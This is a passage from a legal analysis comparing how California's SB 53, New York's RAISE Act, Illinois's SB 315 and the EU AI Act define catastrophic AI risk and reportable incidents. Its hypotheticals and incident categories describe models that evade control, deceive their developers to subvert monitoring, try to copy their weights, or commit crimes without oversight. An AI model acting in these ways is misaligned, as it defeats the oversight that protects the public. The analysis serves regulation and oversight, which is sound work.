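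This vagueness leaves room to argue over whether the definition covers the grid blackout. The model that misjudged demand didn't get around any restraint, so the natural reading is that it did not evade control. A lawyer for the victims' families could reply that the legislature's findings in SB 53 mention catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", and that the Act requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. These arguments have merit, but the findings include loss of control as an example, which is consistent with covering only malfunctions in which a model escapes. The blackout probably remains outside the definition.

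### The exclusions

The Act excludes three sources of risk even when all the other conditions are met.

The first exclusion is for information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. Like the exclusion in SB 1047, it covers a model that merely repeats a published recipe. It probably does not cover a model that takes fragments from ten papers, corrects an error in one of them and produces a working protocol, because the finished protocol does not exist elsewhere in similar form. The other source cannot be a foundation model of any size, so a developer cannot rely on a smaller competitor's chatbot giving the same answer. As with SB 1047, it is unclear whether the exclusion applies once somebody posts that answer on a website.

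The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. If the U.S. military used a frontier model in a lawful cyber operation that killed 200 people, the risk of those deaths would not be a catastrophic risk. The exclusion does not cover state agencies or foreign governments.

The last exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion seems redundant, since the main definition already requires a material contribution.

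### Critical safety incidents

Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

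The first three categories require actual harm, though one minor injury is enough for the first and third. This leads to odd results. A developer must report a critical safety incident if its frontier model stops obeying its operators and a robot the model controls breaks a worker's wrist. But if a foreign intelligence service steals the same model's complete weights, the developer has nothing to report under the first category until somebody is hurt.

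It is unclear whether the second kind requires more than 50 victims. Suppose a model helps a group make enough nerve agent to kill 1,000 people, and the police stop the attack after three deaths. A cautious developer would report the deaths because the risk was catastrophic and people died as a result. A less cautious developer could argue that a catastrophic risk has not "materialized" until the harm passes the threshold.

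Only the fourth kind can cover a near miss, and it is narrow. The model must use deception against its developer, so lying to a customer or openly switching off a monitor does not count. The deception must also happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A model that deceives its developer during an ordinary coding test could qualify, but not one that does so during a test for deception. Finally, the developer must judge that the episode shows a material increase in the risk of a disaster that meets the full definition of catastrophic risk. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) observes that a clause like this determines whether an event that has not yet caused harm is reportable. The July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face tested these categories in practice.

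The harm requirement also weakens the 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. As LawAI notes, except in cases of deception, the deadline will usually apply only when an incident has already hurt someone and threatens to hurt more people.

SB 53's whistleblower protections have their own, slightly different definitions. These refer to foundation models instead of frontier models, so they include a frontier developer's smaller models. They also treat the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if it causes only loss of property. Such a theft can therefore count as a critical safety incident in determining which employees are protected, even though the developer does not have to report it.

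### How the definition changed in 2025

The July text of SB 53 used a separate term, "dangerous capability", for the pathways. A catastrophic risk was a risk of harm on the required scale "involving a dangerous capability", and the bill listed four such capabilities. The September amendments moved the list into the definition of catastrophic risk. They also reworded it to describe what a model does in the incident rather than what it has the capacity to do, though this may matter little in a definition that concerns future risks.

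| Part of the text | July 2025 | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial loss | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, excluding lost equity value |
| Grouping of harm | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Model conducts or assists | Model acts without meaningful human oversight |
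| Crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight |
| Unauthorised access to weights | Reportable in every case | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial damage | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
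| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside tests for deception | Same, if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

Nearly all these changes narrowed the law. According to the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's author narrowed it "to address opposition concerns", including by tightening definitions, adding exclusions and restricting some incidents to actual harm. The analysis does not defend each change on its merits. For example, it gives no safety reason for requiring reports of stolen weights only after an injury. Requiring harm first is difficult to reconcile with the purpose of the reporting system, which the committee describes as identifying potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes".

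The reduction from 100 people to 50 broadened the definition, and the committee did not explain it. In July the committee had praised the "high threshold" of 100 for capturing only the most dire situations. Its September analysis omits that remark and gives only the new number. The lower figure may have been part of a compromise in which the bill's supporters accepted narrower pathways, but the committee's analysis does not confirm this. The practical effect is probably modest, because an event with 51 to 100 victims now meets the casualty test but must still fit a shorter list of pathways. For example, a human-directed cyberattack that kills 80 people would have had too few victims to meet the July definition, and it does not meet the enacted one because its pathway is not on the list.

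### Who sets the thresholds and who reviews them

The Act fixes the size of the harm, but each large developer sets the capability thresholds in its own framework, deciding what level of ability in a model could lead to that harm. Senator Scott Wiener's office said SB 53 "codifies" voluntary commitments that companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made.

In July the committee had asked for the bill to include capability thresholds, because outside experts could test models against them and check what developers reported. It quoted quite different examples, such as a Google threshold for models that could cut the cost of serious cyberattacks by a factor of ten or more and an OpenAI threshold for models that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The committee also obtained an amendment that would have required developers to report the first time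 a model crossed certain thresholds, but the enacted text does not include this requirement.

Two developers can therefore comply with the same definition while setting very different thresholds. One might tighten its safeguards when a model can help a biology student make a known pathogen, and another only when a model can help a specialist design a new one. Since the state can fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, developers have some incentive to set their thresholds high or describe them vaguely. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes breaking each danger into representative scenarios, estimating the additional harm from AI in each, and linking those estimates to measurable indicators such as benchmark scores. This would make companies' thresholds comparable, but SB 53 does not require it.

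There is a reasonable case for leaving the choice to developers, at least at first. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way of generating evidence for later policies, with companies using their technical expertise to design their risk management and government verifying their claims. If the legislature had written capability thresholds into the statute in 2025, it would probably have had to revise them within a year. But verification is difficult when each company has its own standard.

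SB 53 has no built-in process for revising its definition of catastrophic risk. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the three definitions that determine who has to comply: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". "Catastrophic risk" is not on the list, so the department has no duty to consider whether 50 is the right number, whether the crimes should include manslaughter, or whether "evading control" needs a definition. The legislature can still amend any of these at any time.

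The Act does not adjust its $1 billion threshold for inflation, so as prices rise, the definition will cover smaller disasters than the legislature chose. Stix and colleagues adjusted a figure of $1 billion in 2011 to about $1.4 billion to account for inflation. If prices rise as much over the next 14 years, the Act's threshold will be worth only about $700 million in 2025 money.

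## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's legislature passed SB 53. The Act had its own definition of an AI catastrophe, which it called "critical harm", the term used in SB 1047. New York replaced that definition with the one in SB 53 in March 2026, and Illinois adopted the same definition that July.

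### The first version of the RAISE Act

AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the text that passed, which defined a critical harm as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damages to rights in money or property. The harm counted only if a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model caused or materially enabled it, through either a CBRN weapon or a crime that a model committed on its own. The Act had no residual clause like SB 1047's, so harm through any other pathway did not count.

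Under the crime pathway, the model had to act with "no meaningful human intervention", and its conduct had to amount to a crime requiring "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" if committed by a human. Recklessness means ignoring a known serious risk, and gross negligence means missing a risk that should have been obvious. (New York's penal law uses the term "criminal negligence", which means much the same.) The pathway therefore covered manslaughter and criminally negligent homicide as well as deliberate crimes. It also covered soliciting such a crime or helping someone else commit it.

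The 80 deaths in the grid blackout would have fallen short of the threshold. If another 25 people had survived with serious injuries, the total would have been 105. If the model had also ignored repeated warnings of a power shortage, the blackout could have been a critical harm, because a human operator who did the same could face a manslaughter charge. A court would still have had to decide what it means for a model to be reckless. An honest misjudgment probably would not have qualified.

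The Act narrowed the weapons pathway with a test for harm inflicted by a human. It attributed such harm to the developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor, if reasonable safeguards could have prevented or reduced the harm, and if the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable "as a probable consequence". Most weapons cases would have had to pass this test, because a person usually has to release a weapon such as a nerve agent. A developer that put the chance of an attack at 1% could have argued that the attack was not a probable consequence of releasing its model, however many people might die. A court might have read "probable" more loosely, but the clause gave developers a strong defence.

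Developers had 72 hours to report a "safety incident", defined as either a known critical harm or one of four kinds of event: a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of controls, or unauthorised use. Each of these four counted only if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

SB 1047 had a similar list, but it required the incident itself to increase the risk. The difference matters for near misses. If a model in a sealed test environment tries and fails to copy its weights to an outside server, the attempt has arguably not made anyone less safe. New York's wording could still have covered the attempt because it shows that the model is more dangerous than its developer believed.

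### What the amendment changed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it the following year, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier version and replaces "critical harm" with California's "catastrophic risk".

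| Part of the definition | June 2025 | March 2026 | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50 | Wider |
| Financial loss | At least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, excluding lost equity value | Narrower |
| Grouping of harm | No rule | Single incident | Narrower |
| Weapons | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing one | Narrower |
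| Crimes | Any crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Murder, assault, extortion or theft | Narrower |
| Cyberattacks | Only if they met the crime test | Named separately | Slightly wider |
| Human role in crimes and cyberattacks | No meaningful intervention | No meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision | Narrower |
| Evading control | Not a pathway | Third pathway | Wider |
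| Harm that a human inflicts | Must be a probable consequence, among other tests | No special test | Wider |
| Exclusions | None of California's three | Public information, lawful federal activity, other software | Narrower |

Neither definition contains the other. A nerve agent attack that injures 70 people can meet only the new one. If an unsupervised model deliberately burns down an empty $2 billion refinery, only the old one clearly applies, because arson is not on the new list. (The lawyers for the refinery's owner might argue that the model had evaded its user's control.)

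The blackout with 80 deaths had too few victims to meet the old definition. It has enough victims to meet the new definition's threshold but, as under California's law, it probably fits none of the pathways.

Some smaller changes in wording also matter. If a technician watches a model empty thousands of bank accounts and does nothing, the old crime pathway could apply because no human has intervened. Under the new wording, the developer can argue that a human was supervising. The weapons pathway has a similar difference. A model that orders chemicals through dozens of front companies may materially enable an attack, but a court might not call this clerical work "expert-level assistance".

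The single-incident rule could exclude more than either of these. The first version did not limit how harm from one model could be added up, so ten bank thefts of $200 million each, carried out by the model without supervision, could have counted together even if they were months apart.

The two most important extensions are the evasion pathway and the removal of the "probable consequence" test. The first version mentioned evasion of control only as something developers had to test for. Under the new definition, if a model evaded its operators' control and then accidentally killed 60 people, the definition could apply even though its conduct was not a crime. With the "probable consequence" test removed, a 1% risk of a nerve gas attack can now qualify if it is foreseeable and material.

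New York's amendment narrowed the list of reportable incidents more than it narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk. It adopted California's four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require harm. Under the first version, a developer would have had to report the theft of a dangerous model's weights, or an escape that injured nobody, if the event demonstrated an increased risk. Now the developer generally doesn't have to report either until someone is hurt. The new list is broader in one respect, because it includes a minor injury from loss of control even when the event doesn't demonstrate an increased risk of catastrophe.

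The amendment also gave the definition less legal force. The first version prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment removed this prohibition and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. A developer must now publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, but the Act does not forbid it to release the model even if the assessment shows a high risk.

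New York kept its 72-hour deadline and gave its regulator more power than California's has. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the Act, and it may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office could perhaps use this power to require reports of stolen weights before anyone is hurt. A developer would object that the legislature deliberately limited such reports to cases of injury. From 2028 the office must also publish an annual report recommending any updates to the Act, which can include changes to the definition of catastrophic risk. California's annual review does not have to consider that definition.

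### Illinois and its auditors

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The Act repeats the definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, along with the exclusions and the four kinds of critical safety incident. Like New York, Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a frontier AI framework and commission audits begin a year later (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

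The audit requirement is new. (Cooley attributes an annual audit to the first RAISE Act, but the text that passed in June 2025 does not include one.) Each year, a large developer must hire an independent auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

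The auditor checks compliance with "the requirements of this Section", which covers the framework, the transparency reports and the ban on misleading statements. These requirements mostly concern catastrophic risk as the Act defines it. An auditor who finds test results showing that a model often misjudges electricity demand need not record a deviation, because the Act does not require the developer to manage that risk. The auditor would have to record one if the developer had chosen to cover grid failure in its framework. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in another section, so the audit covers the developer's procedures for identifying and responding to incidents, but not directly whether the developer reported them to the state.

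*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports two opposing criticisms of the audits. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, thought the audits were too limited because a developer can follow its own framework and still release something dangerous.

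The text better supports Wisor's point, since it does not ask auditors to decide whether a model is safe. But TechNet is right that auditors will have to use judgment. A framework must explain how the developer identifies capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and an auditor cannot assess that explanation without some view of what "catastrophic risk" covers. If one developer treats a model that ignores its instructions as "evading control" and another does not, their auditors will have to accept both readings or challenge one. Auditors may therefore interpret the definition before any court does.

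### Two bills with different wording

Another bill before Illinois legislators in 2026, HB 4705, used the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 315 but a wider list of incidents. Representative Daniel Didech, who later sponsored SB 315 in the House, introduced HB 4705 as the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. Developers would have had to report any theft or accidental release of a frontier model's weights, even if nobody was hurt, and any loss of control that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. The bill would also have prohibited using or deploying a model that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk.

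HB 4705 shows that a state could keep the shared definition and still require reports of near misses. It also added a separate category of "child safety risk" for chatbots, with a much lower harm threshold, so that the death or injury of one child could make an incident reportable. SB 315 includes neither the near-miss reporting nor the child safety category.

SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would have used a definition of catastrophe to protect developers from liability. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), defines "critical harm" much as the first RAISE Act did. Its thresholds are 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, and its pathways are CBRN weapons and autonomous crime. A developer would not be liable for a critical harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published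 and followed a safety protocol, and had published a transparency report.

When a law shields developers from liability for critical harms, a broader definition of those harms gives the public less protection. SB 3444 includes crimes of ordinary negligence, while the RAISE Act required at least gross negligence, so SB 3444 would have extended the shield to more disasters. The threshold also produces a perverse result. If a developer's carelessness led to 90 deaths through one of the listed pathways, the victims' families could sue under ordinary law, but if it led to 110, a developer that met the bill's conditions would be immune. The families' lawyers would then have to argue that the disaster was too small to be a critical harm, or that it didn't happen through a listed pathway.

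OpenAI supported SB 3444, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The bill did not pass, and the Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. OpenAI also supported SB 315, which does not limit developers' liability under other laws.

### One definition in three states

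Uniform wording has good practical arguments in its favor. Developers usually release the same model throughout the country, and with one definition they can write one framework and assess each model once. In the New York Governor's Office's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, Hochul praised the "unified benchmark" with California. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, Dougherty reports, so a shared standard can work much like a national one. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI has already published a framework designed to align with all three laws. A common definition also helps regulators compare incident reports and lets a court in one state learn from a decision in another.

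California, New York and Illinois now all use California's list of reportable incidents, so they share its gaps. Under the first version of New York's law, a developer subject to both that law and California's would have had to report any incident on either state's list. New York's list covered some thefts of a dangerous model's weights that California's does not, so New York would have received information that is now lost. New York's and Illinois's extra reporting rules mainly make developers report the same incidents sooner.

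The definition also keeps California's political compromises and its unexplained threshold of 50 people, which New York and Illinois could have reconsidered. Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, said in the Governor's release that New York's law "moves beyond" California's in significant ways. That description fits the law's deadlines and new office, but not its definition of catastrophic risk.

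The same wording may mean different things in different states. None of the three definitions specifies which state's criminal law determines what counts as murder or assault, and each state's courts would probably apply their own. In California, assault is an attempt to injure someone violently. In New York, it includes recklessly causing physical injury. In Illinois, it means making someone fear an attack, and actually injuring them is battery, though a court would probably not read the definition so literally. A grid model that ignored repeated warnings and injured 60 people might therefore commit "assault" under New York's law but not under California's.

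The states also differ in how they explain their laws' purposes. California's findings refer to "both malicious uses and malfunctions", which supports the argument that the definition covers accidents. New York's findings omit that reference, and SB 315 has no findings.

Other states are copying parts of the model. According to Wilson Sonsini, Connecticut's SB 5, also from 2026, bases its whistleblower protections on California's and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. The state laws' wording may diverge again if California broadens its incident reporting, as its governor recommended in November 2026. New York and Illinois would then have to amend their own laws or accept a narrower list of reportable incidents.

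## The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates many of the same developers as the three state laws, but its definition of large-scale risk contains neither a number nor a list of pathways. The pathways are listed in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Developers must report "serious incidents", which are defined separately and have a much lower threshold.

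### Systemic risk

The Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models is "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 3*, a page of its online guide to the Act, reproduces the definition, which has three conditions:

- The risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the Union market. This can result from the models' reach, or from harm that they do or could foreseeably do to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society in general.
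- It can spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build products on the model to the people who use them.

This is mainly an outcome-based definition. It applies to a poisoning, a crash or a collapse of public services whether or not anyone built a weapon, committed a crime or lost control of a model. The only measure of size is the word "significant", so a provider (the Act's term for a developer that puts a model on the market) cannot tell from the text whether 50 deaths would qualify.

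The Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so its approach is closer to expected harm than California's. It has no fixed casualty threshold that would exclude a probable attack with 40 victims, as SB 53's casualty test does.

The value chain condition concerns how a danger spreads. If one utility heavily customises a model to run its grid, a flaw in the customised version may affect only that utility, whereas a flaw in a model underlying control software bought by 40 utilities reaches all of them. The Act's recitals, which explain its articles but create no duties, list major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors as examples of systemic risk, so an accidental blackout is at least the kind of event that can count as one.

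### Risks "specific" to advanced models

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A systemic risk must be specific to them, and Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish three ways to read that requirement:

- **By category.** A kind of risk counts only if less advanced models do not pose it at all. This would exclude most dangers, since older models can already give some help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
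- **By level.** A risk counts if its probability and severity, taken together, are significantly higher with the most advanced models.
- **By presence.** A risk counts if it comes from an ability that the most advanced models have, even if weaker models share it. This would bring in large-scale discrimination and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the reading by level prevails. That reading fits the Act's definition of risk, and a recital describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities.

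Under the reading by level, whether a model's risk counts as systemic can depend on what older models can do. Suppose the newest model gives an amateur a 5% chance of making a working nerve agent, while a model from two years ago gives a 1% chance. The risk is specific to advanced capabilities and can count as systemic. If the older model also gives a 5% chance, the risk no longer counts, although the newest model is just as dangerous. SB 53 takes the opposite approach, since its exclusion for public information does not cover answers available only from other chatbots.

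The grid blackout is a hard case under this reading. A provider could argue that older models misjudge electricity demand more often than new ones, so the risk falls as capabilities improve. One could reply that no utility would have let an older model run a grid, and that the danger arises only once models are good enough to be trusted with one. The more utilities wait for better models, the stronger this reply seems, but the Act does not settle the point.

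Hacker and colleagues object that the definition confuses how serious a risk is with which companies should have to manage it. For example, less advanced image generators have produced fake nude pictures of real people on a large scale. A legislature might reasonably exempt small companies or older models to save companies money, but Hacker and colleagues think it should use an explicit threshold, without implying that only the most advanced models can pose a systemic risk.

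Hacker and colleagues also criticise the requirement of an impact on the Union market. The term "systemic risk" comes from financial regulation. A 2010 EU regulation uses it for disruptions of the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. If the AI Act's market test covers only commercial effects, large-scale discrimination might barely count. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader reading in which fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes up the market, but accept that the wording is not conclusive.

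The choice matters less for disasters inside the EU, since a long power failure or an attack that killed hundreds of people would also disrupt commerce. But if a model on sale in Germany helps someone carry out a chemical attack in Brazil, it is unclear whether the risk of that attack has a significant impact on the Union market.

### Which models the rules cover

Article 51 of the Act determines which models are "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws.

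Article 51 does not mention public health, the Union market or the value chain. Taken literally, it classifies any model with high-impact capabilities as a model with systemic risk, whatever dangers the model poses. Hacker and colleagues argue that a model must have high-impact capabilities and must also pose a risk that meets the definition in Article 3. Otherwise the law would cover a model that could not cause systemic harm, for instance because of near-perfect guardrails.

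The European Commission takes a position between these two in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model with high-impact capabilities falls under the rules immediately. The Commission accepts that such a model may, exceptionally, not present systemic risks, and the provider can argue that its model is an exception. The provider has the burden of rebutting the presumption and must comply while the Commission considers the case.

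However, the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason for exempting a model, because the underlying risk still needs managing. This seems right, since a provider released from the Act's duties because of its good guardrails would no longer have a duty under those rules to maintain the guardrails. A provider would have a more promising argument if benchmark results showed that the model lacks advanced capabilities despite the large amount of compute used to train it.

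The Commission also treats "most advanced" as a level that rises as models improve. Hacker and colleagues point out that a model could lose its classification because a competitor released a better one, without becoming any safer itself. The computing threshold has the opposite problem because it stays fixed while ordinary models grow. The chairs of the Code of Practice discussed this threshold in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these rules, warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it.

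Like the state laws, these rules do not cover a specialised grid controller. Under the guidelines, for example, a model trained only to simulate weather or physical systems is not a general-purpose model, even if its training took 10^24 operations. The Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems may apply to such a controller.

### The Code of Practice and its four risks

The Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models with systemic risk and names four risks that every signatory must assess for each model.

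| Specified risk | What it covers | Nearest pathway in the state laws |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons or materials easier to obtain | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a weapon |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | A model evading the control of its developer or user |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight |
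| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | None |

The list defines risks by pathway and has no severity threshold. A signatory must examine whether its model helps people obtain nerve agents, but need not first estimate how many people might die. The cyber offence category is also much wider than California's, because it covers help for "malicious actors" who direct the attack themselves. For example, a signatory would have to assess the risk of a gang using its model to steal $3 billion online, even if the gang supervised every step.

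The choice of these four risks was a compromise. Hacker and colleagues describe tension during drafting over whether to focus on extreme dangers or give equal attention to harms such as discrimination, which may already affect many people. Fundamental rights appear in the Code as a general type of risk, but among the four specified risks they come up only briefly, under harmful manipulation.

### Finding and judging other risks

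The four listed risks are a minimum. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also requires signatories to list other risks that could be systemic. They start from the types of harm in the Act's definition and consider examples such as major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure. They must also take account of past serious incidents and near misses.

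The signatory then analyses the nature and source of each risk. The essential characteristics of a systemic risk repeat the three conditions in the Act. Other characteristics, such as the speed of the harm and the difficulty of reversing it, support treating a risk as systemic but are not required. Possible sources include dangerous knowledge, a tendency to seek power, unreliable performance and access to critical infrastructure.

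A signatory therefore could not ignore the grid blackout on the ground that it involves no attacker. If the signatory concluded that the risk was systemic, it would have to do the following:

1. Write one or more scenarios in which the risk comes about, such as a cold night on which the model underestimates demand.
2. Model the risk by specifying the pathways to harm. The Code calls this "systemic risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a narrower meaning in cybersecurity.
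3. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate" or a range of numbers, for example a 1–2% chance of €2–5 billion in damage.
4. Decide whether the risk is acceptable under criteria that the signatory has set in advance.

The Act defines systemic risk broadly by its effects, the Code adds four named pathways, and signatories identify any other risks from their own models. This approach can cover dangers that legislators did not foresee, much as SB 1047's residual clause could. It also has a similar weakness, because each company has to judge which unnamed risks are serious enough to include. Hacker and colleagues doubt that providers will give other risks the same attention as the four named ones. A provider that wanted to save effort could conclude early that grid failure is not specific to advanced capabilities.

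For each of the four specified risks, the acceptance criteria must include measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one the model has not yet reached. A signatory might set one tier at helping a trained chemist solve a problem and a higher one at guiding a novice through every step of making a nerve agent. The signatory must also leave a safety margin, since tests may underestimate a model and users may get around its safeguards. For other risks, it can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

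Signatories may develop, sell or use a model only if they judge each risk and the overall risk to be acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. SB 53 has no comparable rule, so a California developer that publishes a worrying assessment may still release the model unless its own framework prohibits this.

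But Samwald and colleagues do not specify what level of risk is acceptable. As in California, two companies can set very different thresholds, though the EU's regulator has more information with which to challenge them. Signatories must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, their framework and a detailed justification for releasing each model, generally without redactions. (Developers' own threat models come from their safety frameworks, which differ considerably.)

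### What is binding

The Act itself is binding. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Following the Code is one way for providers to show that they comply.

Signing the Code has practical benefits, because the European Commission will focus on whether signatories follow it and may consider their commitments when setting fines. Hacker and colleagues say signatories have a "presumption of conformity", but the Commission's guidelines reserve that presumption for companies that comply with harmonised standards, the official technical standards that should eventually replace the Code. Samwald and colleagues also say that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

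A provider that does not sign the Code must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. The Commission suggests that such providers compare their own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. The Code therefore has some influence even over companies that reject it. A non-signatory could argue that harmful manipulation is not a systemic risk under Article 3, but it would have to defend that view to a regulator that helped to produce the Code's list of systemic risks. The Commission can also give a code general validity throughout the EU.

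The guidelines do not bind providers either. They set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Code cannot change the statutory terms, because its glossary gives the Act's definitions priority in any conflict.

### Serious incidents

The definition of a serious incident does not refer to systemic risk at all. Under Article 3(49), it is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

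- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- the infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is outcome-based and has a very low severity threshold. One death is enough, even if it results from an honest mistake. The blackout that killed 80 people would qualify because of the deaths. If nobody had been hurt, it would be less clear whether the blackout qualified, because a power cut that ends the next morning may be serious without being irreversible.

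The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Signatories of the Code accept fixed deadlines, which run from the time they learn that their model was involved. The deadlines apply even if signatories only reasonably suspect that the model led to the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
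| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The Code explicitly includes serious harm to mental health, which may not count as "serious injury" in California because the term is undefined there. A signatory must also send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The law firm act legal's commentary *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes the Commission's template for these reports, in which the Commission asks for the chain of events and a root cause analysis. The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

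The statutory definition excludes near misses because it requires harm. Signatories of the Code must consider near misses when identifying risks, and should describe any relevant pattern of them when reporting an actual incident. They do not have to report a near miss on its own.

### Models, systems and property

The definition of a serious incident covers incidents involving an "AI system", but Article 55 imposes the reporting duty on providers of models. A model is only one component of a system. A chatbot, for example, combines a model with an interface and other software. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the Act originally covered only systems with a specific purpose, and that legislators added the rules on general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 but did not adapt the definition.

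The Commission's more detailed guidance on the definition does not fill this gap because it is for providers of high-risk AI systems, who report to national authorities under a different article (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

The word "property" is another problem because, according to the Institute for Law & AI, it appears to mean physical objects, at least for AI systems. Suppose that a model destroys a bank's electronic records, which would cost €2 billion to replace, without damaging any equipment. SB 53 expressly counts "intangible" property, so the loss could exceed its threshold. Under the EU definition, the same loss might not count as harm to property. The incident might still be reportable if, for example, the bank's payment systems were critical infrastructure and could not be restored.

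The European Commission has addressed both problems in its guidelines. It applies the four listed results to incidents and malfunctions of models as well as systems. It also treats serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure as reportable, including cyberattacks and the copying of the model's weights by a person or by the model itself. It reasons that such breaches may affect the provider's other duties to manage systemic risk and maintain cybersecurity.

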